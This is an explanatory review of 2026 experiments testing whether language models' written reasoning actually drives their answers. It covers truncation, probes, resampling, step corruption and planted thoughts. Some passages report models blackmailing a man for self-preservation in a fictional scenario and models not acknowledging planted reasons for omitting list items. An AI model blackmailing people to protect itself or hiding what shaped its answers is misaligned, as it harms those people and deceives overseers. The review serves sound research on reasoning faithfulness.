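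To truncate a piece of reasoning, the experimenter splits it into sentences and gives the model the question with no reasoning, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on. Each time, the experimenter marks the reasoning as finished, starts the reply with words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's answer and the probability the model assigns to it. This example uses invented figures for 47 × 36.

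| Last sentence kept | Forced answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1682 | 0.20 |
| Split 36 into 30 and 6. | 1682 | 0.24 |
| 47 × 30 is 1410. | 1682 | 0.33 |
| 47 × 6 is 282. | 1692 | 0.95 |
| The total is 1692. | 1692 | 0.98 |
| Check: 1692 ÷ 36 is 47. | 1692 | 0.99 |

If *p*ᵢ is the probability after *i* sentences, the contribution of sentence *i* is

$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}.$$

The third sentence contributes the most, 0.62. The model reaches 1692 before writing it because it can do the last addition internally. But the third sentence would not have been enough without the second, which supplied the 1410.

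In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) call the sentence with the largest contribution the "commitment boundary". They looked for it in reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

In practice, they measured the probability of only the answer's first token. This can mislead, because a model that writes digits separately begins both 1682 and 1692 with the token "1", so they discarded traces (single pieces of reasoning) where different answers began with the same token. This affected about 9% of traces on average, but 57% for Gemma on AIME.

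### Where the answer settles

The answer usually settled abruptly. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the sentence that contributed most typically contributed 4.6 times as much as the next. Depending on the question set, the answer settled on average after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma and 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B. This point varied more between models than between question sets.

Before that point, the models often gave one or more other answers with some confidence. GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500 averaged 688 tokens when the model gave other answers first and 306 when it went straight to its final answer. Different traces for the same problem also tended to pass through the same wrong answers, so these were probably not random. Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the answer had settled as before, so they are a poor sign that the answer is still changing.

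Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME problems, adding or subtracting at most 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the settling point, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% before and 72% after.

These two conditions differ in more than the position of the changes. To test early changes, the researchers removed everything after the settling point, so the model had no later text to repair the damage with. To test late changes, they kept the whole trace, including the undamaged sentences that had settled the answer. A closer comparison would keep the later text in both cases. Changing half of the numbers in the later text also changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs, although Scalena and colleagues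 conclude that this text has little or no influence.

The study also can't show how often a model needs its reasoning, because Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the model couldn't answer correctly without reasoning and reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. This selection guaranteed that they would find a rise in probability. Their finding that most of the rise occurred in one sentence is still informative, because the selection didn't guarantee it.

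Ballon and colleagues, who did not select traces in this way, cut each trace at every tenth of its length and forced an answer to every question. On GPQA Diamond, their five models got 31–42% right with no reasoning and 49–73% with all of it, and accuracy rose fastest after 60% of the text. Average accuracy could rise gradually even if the answers in individual traces changed abruptly, because those changes may come at different points in different traces.

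Reasoning also made some answers worse. On 7–11% of the GPQA Diamond questions, a model answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly after its full reasoning. Scalena's selection would have excluded all of these cases.

A forced answer can also depend on how the text ends. Qwen3-8B became less accurate when Ballon and colleagues added the last tenth of its reasoning. In 27% of its traces, the model had used the formatting for a boxed final answer, which biased its forced answer towards option A. An experimenter who tested only complete traces would have underestimated how much the reasoning helped.

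### Running out of tokens

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, report that partial reasoning can be worse than none. They measured how many tokens a model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. The table shows some of their results on AIME problems.

| Model | Token limit | No written reasoning | Reasoning within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
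| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 67% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 47% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 53% | 17% |

Grok 4.1 was hardly affected. It got 83% right with 10% of its usual tokens and 97% with 70%. Su and colleagues leave the explanation for future work.

All these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 30, the number of AIME problems in a year. DeepSeek's fall from 53% to 17% therefore means it solved 5 problems instead of 16, a difference too large to blame on chance. Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning misleads models, but the fall may have another cause. They describe no step that forces an answer when the tokens run out, so a model that reaches the limit halfway through a calculation may not answer, and the scoring would count that as wrong.

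Another of their results also suggests that the replies ended before the answer. When Gemini had to reason in comments, without code, it solved none of the 30 problems at the 30% and 50% limits, although it could solve 20 of them with no written reasoning. A misled model would probably still get some easy problems right.

The condition without reasoning is also doubtful. The researchers relied on instructions to stop the model from writing more than the answer, and they set its token limit as a share of what it normally used in that condition. An AIME answer is at most three digits long, so if DeepSeek had normally written only the answer, half of its usual tokens would often have been too few to finish it. Its result of 53% suggests that it normally wrote more.

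Su and colleagues found that Gemini did much better under the same limits when it reasoned in code, getting 43% and 47% right. They suggest that unfinished code still contains useful structure. But they got the answers by running the code, so a short program could leave most of the calculation to the computer.

Missing answers can also distort results in the opposite direction. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) studied a failure in which a model commits to a bad answer, such as advising someone to walk to a car wash without asking how the car will get there. With reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model committed to a wrong answer in 45–95% of runs, depending on the condition. With 4,096 tokens, it did so in 85–100%. In 31 of the 35 runs that produced no answer, the limit cut the model off mid-reasoning. Counting these as runs without a wrong answer made reasoning look helpful.

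### Models that start reasoning again

A reasoning model normally writes a special marker when its reasoning ends and its answer begins. Inserting this marker early doesn't always stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it whenever the model gave a sufficiently confident trial answer. QwQ-32B then wrote the marker again in 33.9% of cases, averaged over five question sets. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output did so in 16.3%, but Qwen3-14B in only 1.3%.

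Between the two markers, the models mostly went on reasoning. They wrote "wait" there but hardly ever after the second marker. The more reasoning the experimenters had cut, the longer the text between the markers tended to be (correlation 0.67). On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model wrote a second marker in about 40% of the cases where the experimenters had cut more than 90% of its reasoning, but never when it had ended its reasoning by itself.

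Koh and colleagues then made the model pay more attention to the inserted marker, which greatly reduced the extra reasoning. They describe accuracy as largely preserved, but in their breakdown, among the 178 answers for which the DeepSeek model had resumed reasoning, the number correct fell from 155 to 135. Accuracy on the other questions rose slightly. So continuing seems to have helped the model in some of the cases where it resumed reasoning, even though it had usually given a confident trial answer just before.

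An experimenter who inserts the marker and lets the model write freely may therefore be measuring new reasoning. Scalena and colleagues largely avoided this by starting the final answer for the model, and Ballon and colleagues largely avoided it by allowing only one token.

### Reading an answer before the model writes it

A probe resembles the random beep more closely than truncation does, because it doesn't require the model to give an answer, which the model might compute only when asked.

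In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on five small models that answered yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning. They then averaged the activations for questions on which the model eventually answered yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}.$$

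For a new question, the probe predicts yes if the activations point in a direction close enough to **w**. The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a random yes-question above a random no-question. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The probes scored at least 0.988 for every model on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81–0.96 on sports questions, and only 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most. This fits the idea that a model has to work out a deduction in its text but can often judge an anachronism immediately.

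However, a high score doesn't mean that the model could already have given its final answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe on anachronisms scored 1.000 after rounding. Yet the model got 75% of those questions right when told to answer at once and 87% when it reasoned, so it must have changed its answer on at least 12% of them. The activations contained enough information to predict where the reasoning would lead, but that doesn't mean they contained a decision. Since the question determines the correct answer, a good enough probe could also compute part of the answer itself.

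To find out whether the models used this information, the researchers added or subtracted a multiple of **w** at every token the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction did. After one push, a model justified its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The direction clearly influences answers, but the experiment doesn't show that the model reached its answer independently of the written reasoning. The push continued throughout the reasoning, and the false sentence about Messi may itself have led to the wrong answer. In a reasoning model, the push rarely changed the answer.

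*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that simple probes could also predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool (an external program) before any visible reasoning. Altering the activations changed some of these decisions and the length of the reasoning. Deciding whether to use a calculator may take much less work than doing the calculation, so an early decision of this kind is weak evidence about whether the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer.

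### Easy questions and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with forced answers in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to read the reasoning so far and report which answer, if any, it pointed to. They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it weren't.

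Probes that used the activations for a single token did little better than chance. The successful probes used the activations for all the text so far, giving some tokens more weight than others. On corrected MMLU questions, the best of these predicted the model's final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the reasoning.

On these mostly factual questions, probes and forced answers often gave the final answer from the start, long before Gemini could find it in the written reasoning. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started close to chance and improved together.

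Boppana and colleagues compared how accuracy rose along the reasoning for the probe and for Gemini. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap between easy and hard questions was much smaller in that model. Among versions of R1 tested on MMLU, a probe could read the answer earlier in larger models, although those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters differed little.

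Part of the early gap comes from the experiment's design. Gemini had instructions to give no answer unless the text pointed to one, so it had little chance of answering correctly before the model had written anything useful. A large gap at the start therefore mostly shows that the model could answer without reasoning. Switching the reasoning off is a simpler experiment that measures nearly the same thing.

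Boppana and colleagues found that the amount of performative reasoning depended on difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more. These findings may not conflict, because Scalena's group had removed every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Boppana's group would expect the most performative text in those traces.

Some of the long reasoning did reflect changes in the model's leaning. On a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, it wrote about the difference in Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Across responses, the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps where the probe was confident throughout the response, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. The abstract's claim that such turning points occur "almost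 exclusively" in responses with large shifts is too strong for a difference of this size. Whether turning points came before or after shifts in the probe's prediction also varied between models.

The probes were accurate enough to be used to stop reasoning early. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 when a probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, it saved 33% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. These savings show that even on hard questions, models sometimes keep writing well after they could have answered. Goodfire adds that calling reasoning performative doesn't mean the model is deceptive.

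### The next word or the final answer

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may instead be detecting the name the model is about to write. Just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. If that candidate happens to be the final answer, the probe's output will look like evidence of a decision, even if the model has not yet made one.

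Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated Qwen3.5-4B's final answer from the candidate it was about to mention. They looked at moments when the model was about to mention a wrong candidate while solving an artificial task, which it got 98.7% right when it wrote out its reasoning. One probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time. Another, trained on the same activations, identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Before the reasoning began, a probe for the final answer did no better than chance. Sixteen tokens before the model stated its conclusion, the final answer still could not be decoded. One token before, the probe got it right 85.7% of the time.

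This doesn't refute the earlier results, because the pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own baseline by 23. The final-answer probe worked even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, this probe predicted that wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was detecting the model's own answer and not just working out the correct one.

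The two experiments used different models, tasks and kinds of probe, and Han and colleagues couldn't determine which of these differences reversed the pattern. Their attempt at a matched comparison failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. Perhaps the artificial task required the model to work out its answer in the text, while many MMLU questions only required it to recall one. That would agree with Boppana's contrast between easy and hard questions.

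### Text that comes after the answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, followed nine models' reasoning step by step on seven question sets. They mostly used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into word probabilities as if they came from the last layer. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 and whether it had already appeared in the text. The two checks agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 92% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task.

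Disagreement can go in either direction. A model may name the correct option while it is still considering others, so the text seems to reach the answer before the model does. The remaining 38% therefore doesn't measure how often models conceal an answer they already have.

The researchers sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. The largest type, 58.0% of the mismatches, consisted of steps where the probability of the answer hardly changed. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had settled on an answer, and note that its preferred answer never changed during them. But they selected these steps because little was changing, so that result is unsurprising.

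Their truncation test has a similar weakness. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting the same trace at a random step. A random cut will often come before the model has reached the answer, so we'd expect this result whether or not the later text affected the answer.

Their swapped-text test is better. They replaced the text of these steps with text from elsewhere and left the rest of the trace in place. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points (*p* = 0.78), whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more. This is good evidence that the answer didn't depend on the content of those steps. However, the test covered only steps that fitted no other type, and in a large sample of mismatched steps, 68% fitted more than one type.

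Li and colleagues think the swap also makes it less likely that these steps are useful checks, but that doesn't follow, because a check has no effect on an answer that is already right. In the invented trace above, the last sentence divides 1692 by 36, and replacing it with nonsense would leave the answer at 1692. If the previous sentence had given the total as 1682, the division would have exposed the mistake, and replacing the division with nonsense might have left the model with the wrong answer.

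Scalena and colleagues' method for locating the settling point also hides successful checks. If a late check overturns a wrong answer, the probability of the final answer rises at that check, and the method will usually place the settling point there. The text after the settling point is therefore mostly text that did not overturn an answer.

To find out whether later text can correct mistakes, an experimenter has to start with a mistake. Ballon and colleagues did this by taking partial reasoning that had led one model to a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond and giving it to another model, usually a stronger one. With the first fifth of the reasoning, the second model answered correctly in 21–34% of cases when it had to answer at once, and in 43–68% when it could continue reasoning. With the first four fifths, the ranges were 16–25% and 26–50%. Further text clearly can rescue an answer, though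 less often once the faulty reasoning is long. (The second model hadn't written the mistakes itself, and a model may be worse at spotting its own.)

### Tests that change what they measure

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue that interfering with a model's reasoning can change how the model reaches its answer. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in steps, such as 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. When they changed one digit of a number, the model's next result followed the change only 39.3% of the time on average.

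They suspected that the model relied on the written numbers until it detected that one was wrong. To test this, they left the text unchanged and altered the number inside the model, one layer at a time. For the second addition, changes at layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model follow the altered number. Earlier and later changes mostly left the original result in place. Their explanation is that an early change gives the model time to detect the error and work around it, while a late change comes after it has computed the result.

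The researchers also changed the text while forcing the model to use its attention pattern from unaltered problems. The model then followed the altered number more often. This suggests it normally responds to a suspicious number by drawing on other parts of the text. They ran these experiments mainly on one step of one simple task, and most of the other steps showed the effect less clearly. In harder reasoning, a model may be less able to recognise that a number is wrong.

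If Kang and colleagues are right, an answer that survives a change to the text may still have depended on the original. In Scalena's experiment, for example, the answer survived in 95% of runs when 20% of the later numbers were wrong. The model may not have used the later text at all, or it may have detected the inconsistency and relied on the earlier numbers. Truncation avoids this problem because it leaves the remaining text unchanged, but it replaces the model's own continuation with a prompt for an answer. A probe can read the activations without changing them, but then it can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

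## Experiments that change what the reasoning says

Truncation and probes can show when a model is able to give its answer, but not which sentences the answer depends on. To find those sentences, an experimenter can remove a sentence, make it false, or insert a thought the model never wrote. Training a model on wrong reasoning from the start is a related experiment, but it tests what the model can learn, not how it uses a particular text.

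### Removing a sentence

The simplest procedure is to take finished reasoning, delete one sentence, and ask the model for an answer based on the rest. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* did this with 16 models and six kinds of question. It calls the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer *necessity*. It also showed the model each sentence alone, and it calls the share that brought back the original answer *sufficiency*. Reasoning can be necessary as a whole even if no single sentence in it is, because the other sentences may make up for the missing one.

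The table shows some of their results. The sentiment questions ask whether a review is positive or negative.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
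| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74–88% for necessity on five of the six tasks, but 24% on medical questions. The researchers conclude that o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models reason genuinely, that most other models write decorative steps, and that reinforcement learning causes this difference.

The figures for o4-mini look wrong. A sentiment question has only two possible answers, and the model still had the review in every test. Guessing would have produced the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini gave it only 1.6% of the time. Just shuffling the sentences of its reasoning changed its answer 91% of the time. Probably many replies were blank or the scoring software misread them, and the researchers counted these as changed answers. A similar problem had already affected Claude's results on a news-sorting task, where its necessity fell from 73%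 to 3.5% after the researchers corrected the software that extracted its answers.

The two DeepSeek models in the comparison are also poor evidence for the conclusion about reinforcement learning, because they are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output.

Low necessity is harder to produce by accident, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is decorative. GPT-5.4 could reread the review, so it could answer without any particular sentence about it. The researchers reply that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 redundant routes to the answer, which they consider absurd. But this reverses their own bound. If *k* routes limit necessity to 1/*k*, a necessity of 0.1% means that *k* is at most 1,000. Two complete routes would be enough to make necessity low, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact.

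Kimi K2.5 solved 96% of the GSM8K problems with reasoning and 2% without, yet removing a sentence almost never changed its answer. The researchers call this scaffolding and think that its steps are interchangeable. A simpler explanation is that solutions repeat themselves. Deleting "47 × 30 is 1410" does little damage if a later line still reads "1410 + 282 is 1692". (The 2% is also doubtful, since Kimi scored 0% on the two-way sentiment questions when it had to answer directly.)

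### Letting the model write on from an earlier point

Deleting one sentence from a finished text leaves in place everything the model wrote because of that sentence. Resampling removes this later text too. The experimenter cuts the text just before the sentence and has the model continue from there many times.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only those in which the model had replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. The importance of sentence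 *i* is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(\text{answer} \mid \text{sentence } i \text{ replaced}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{sentence } i \text{ kept})\,\right],$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if both sets of continuations lead to the same mix of answers, and grows as the mixes differ.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first worked toward 20, because each of the five digits takes up four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three digits. Suppose the model writes that it should check this by converting the number, and that 80% of continuations then end in 19 and 20% in 20, compared with 30% and 70% without this sentence. The importance of the sentence is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58, although the sentence contains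 no calculation.

Using resampling, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences which made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were the most important, and that calculations were less important. When they instead forced an answer after each sentence, calculations mattered most. These results are compatible because once the model has decided to convert a number, it will do the conversion in nearly every continuation, so restarting just before the conversion changes little. But the model may be unable to answer until it has done the conversion. Low importance under resampling therefore doesn't mean that the model could skip the step.

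The main results come from one model and 20 solutions, although the researchers also applied their methods to other reasoning models. They also used the model's attention to measure the influence of sentences, but these measures agreed only weakly with resampling (correlations of about 0.2). Resampling takes a lot of computation because it requires hundreds of continuations for each prompt. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes can predict a sentence's importance from the model's activations, which would take much less computation.

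A model may also bring back the idea that the experimenter removed. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They used a fictional scenario in which a model can protect itself by blackmailing a man over an affair. In four reasoning models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect on that choice. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

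The experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that writing about self-preservation doesn't drive the blackmail. They suggest that self-preservation itself doesn't drive it either, but the threat to the model was still in the prompt and could have influenced the plan without being mentioned in the reasoning.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define both properties as probabilities, following Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Let *y* be the right answer, and let $A_{do(S)}$ be the answer the model gives when the experimenter puts the reasoning *S* in place. The probability of sufficiency is

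$$PS = P\left(A_{do(S)} = y \mid A \neq y\right).$$

This is the chance that inserting *S* would correct an answer that had been wrong with other reasoning or none. For the necessity of one step, the experimenter replaces the step with a wrong one, and the model writes a new continuation. Call the resulting text *S′*. The probability of necessity is

$$PN = P\left(A_{do(S')} \neq y \mid A = y\right),$$

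the chance that a right answer would become wrong. If the original reasoning always leads to the right answer, the chance that a step is both necessary and sufficient reduces to

$$PNS = 1 - P\left(A_{do(S')} = y\right).$$

If someone replaces the step "47 × 30 is 1410" and the model still gets 1692 in eight of ten continuations, the step scores 0.2. The model can recover from this change because it writes a new continuation, which it can't do when someone deletes a step from a finished text. A step can therefore score high on one measure and low on the other.

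The researchers used these scores to discard steps that a solution didn't need. On GSM8K, one version of the method cut solutions from 114 tokens to 27 on average, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The method uses the known right answers, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that models would do better if they wrote less. On AIME problems, length fell only from 531 to 523 tokens. The method prunes only solutions that reach the right answer, and just one in six of the AIME solutions did at the start, so the small drop may not mean that hard problems need nearly every step.

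### Making a step false

Corrupting a step shows whether the model follows what is there. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made single steps false in reasoning given to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For example, they changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". They then cut off everything after the false step and measured the model's margin *M*, which is how far the right answer's score is ahead of the best wrong answer's. The influence of the step is

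$$100 \times \frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{false}}}{|M_{\text{original}}|}.$$

If the margin falls from 10 to 4, the influence is 60. On GSM8K, average influence was about 96 for both DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1, and 61 for Gemma 2. On logic puzzles with invented words ("Every wumpus is a zumpus"), it was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma. Gemma got 99% of the puzzles right, but its margin grew when a step was false.

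In Ye and colleagues' table, influence peaks anywhere from 63% to 100% of the way through the reasoning, and on the logic puzzles it peaks at the last step for two of the three models. These results don't support their claim that influence peaks 70–85% of the way through and then declines, so that the last steps contribute little or even do harm.

They also acknowledge a flaw in the design. Every test that makes a step false also cuts the text after it, so a small effect might mean that the model doesn't rely on the step, or that the earlier steps were already enough. Gemma may likewise have gained confidence because the later text was gone, not because a step was false. Making the same cut without a false step would separate these explanations. Another problem is that the false step is always the last thing the model reads before it answers. Near the end of a solution, the number in that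 step may be the answer itself, and the model may just copy it.

### Copying the last line

Suppose a solution reads "47 × 30 is 1410. 47 × 6 is 282. The answer is 1692." The next table compares two imaginary models that read altered versions of it. One copies the number after "the answer is", while the other adds the two products and ignores the last sentence.

| What the model reads | Copying model | Adding model |
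|---|---|---|
| The original solution | 1692 | 1692 |
| 1410 changed to 1510 | 1692 | 1792 |
| Last line changed to 1693 | 1693 | 1692 |
| 1410 changed to 1510, last line removed | Nothing to copy | 1792 |

The last line of the copying model's reasoning states the answer but contains no computation. An experimenter who tested the model might still conclude that the important computation happens there and that the first step has no influence. To learn whether the model can use the products, the experimenter has to remove that line.

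In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted parts of GSM8K solutions and gave them to Qwen 2.5-3B to read. The model was right 97% of the time with an intact solution, and did just as well when Garcia corrupted the first or middle third. Accuracy fell to 21% when he corrupted the last third, which contained the line "The answer is" and a number. Without that line, the model was right 96% of the time with intact steps and 92% with a corrupted last third, a drop of 4 points instead of 76.

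Garcia also combined right and wrong steps with right and wrong last lines. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer.

| Steps | Last line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

When the last line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. So at least some of the time, the models could use the steps to give the right answer despite a wrong last line. Garcia emphasises how little the steps mattered, but that is true only when the last line was right.

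Larger models copied less. With the same wording, Qwen 2.5 followed a wrong last line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 1% of the time at 32 billion. A more forceful ending raised the smaller model's figure to 100%. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a heading above the question, the 7-billion-parameter model followed it only 2% of the time. Copying is therefore mostly a danger in studies of small models, but many corruption studies use them, including the one by Ye and colleagues.

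The copying happens when a model reads a finished solution. To study how models write one, Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through its own solutions and asked for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% at the end, so it seems to have needed the steps while writing, even though it would ignore them when reading the finished solution. Lanham and colleagues largely avoided copying in their 2023 experiment because their model wrote its own ending after each inserted mistake. Copying may help explain why so many answers stayed the same when Scalena and colleagues changed numbers after the answer had settled, if intact copies of the answer remained.

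It may also explain an odd result for DeepSeek-R1. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's reasoning with random reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long thinking section and then a shorter set of steps, so they replaced one and kept the other.

| Model and text replaced | Addition: before | Addition: after | Multiplication: before | Multiplication: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
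| GPT-4: steps | 99.8% | 99.4% | 81.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1: thinking section | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1: steps | 99.6% | 27.8% | 99.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-4's results make sense if it could add without help but needed its written steps to multiply. DeepSeek-R1's results need a different explanation, because random steps hurt its addition more than its multiplication, even though addition is easier. The right working was still in its thinking section, but it often followed the random steps, which appeared closer to the answer. Fu and colleagues regard R1's dependence on its steps as a sign of sounder reasoning than GPT-4's. On addition, though, this dependence led R1 to give wrong answers to sums it had already solved. Those wrong answers are clear evidence that R1 uses its steps, but they don't show that it needs them.

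### Planting a thought

An experimenter can also add a thought at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue as if the thought were its own. Hao, Chen and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), using 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The added thought contained an instruction to leave that item out and a reason for doing so. In an extreme version, the reason was hatred of humans. In a plausible version, it was, for example, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

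The experiment tested three models under three conditions, with 100 attempts at each list, and produced 45,000 replies. After planting a thought, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item and counted how often it acknowledged the planted reason.

| Model | Item included: nothing planted | Extreme thought | Plausible thought | Reason acknowledged: extreme | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
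| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted thoughts made the item appear 56 to 93 percentage points less often. This is strong evidence that the models use what is in their reasoning, but it doesn't show that they need reasoning to make such lists. Following an explicit order to leave something out is also much easier than detecting a false step in a calculation.

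The rates of acknowledgement are low partly because they include replies that the planted thought didn't change. Hao and colleagues asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 replies with a planted thought, even when the item still appeared. DeepSeek-R1 included the item in 43.6% of replies after a plausible thought. If every acknowledgement came from the other 56.4%, the rate among changed lists was about 63%, not 35%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme thoughts only from 5% to 7%, so it still rarely repeated those.

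The follow-up answers also provide little evidence about whether written reasoning is faithful. In these replies, the reasoning contained the real cause of the omission in plain words. The explanation that left out this cause came afterwards, as did Claude's account of carrying the 1.

Planted sentences sometimes have little effect. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or other options into reasoning that was heading towards blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning changed the final decision very little. Sentences expressing the same kind of thought had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

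The immediate reactions were more alike. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan within a few lines after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of its own. Perhaps it soon returned to its earlier plan after the handwritten doubts. An experimenter who used only handwritten sentences might therefore conclude that doubts don't influence the decision, when the problem was that these doubts didn't fit the surrounding text.

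### Training on wrong reasoning

The experiments described so far interfered with the reasoning of models that had already learned from ordinary text. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the reasoning that models learned from. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems, such as how many organs the manatees in a salt marsh have. The arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 22, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22. A program can check each step against the problem.

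Some models learned from valid solutions and some from solutions to other problems. Others learned from solutions in which the researchers had scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences, and one learned to give only the answer. The training problems had up to 15 operations. The table shows how often each model was right.

| Reasoning in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
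|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
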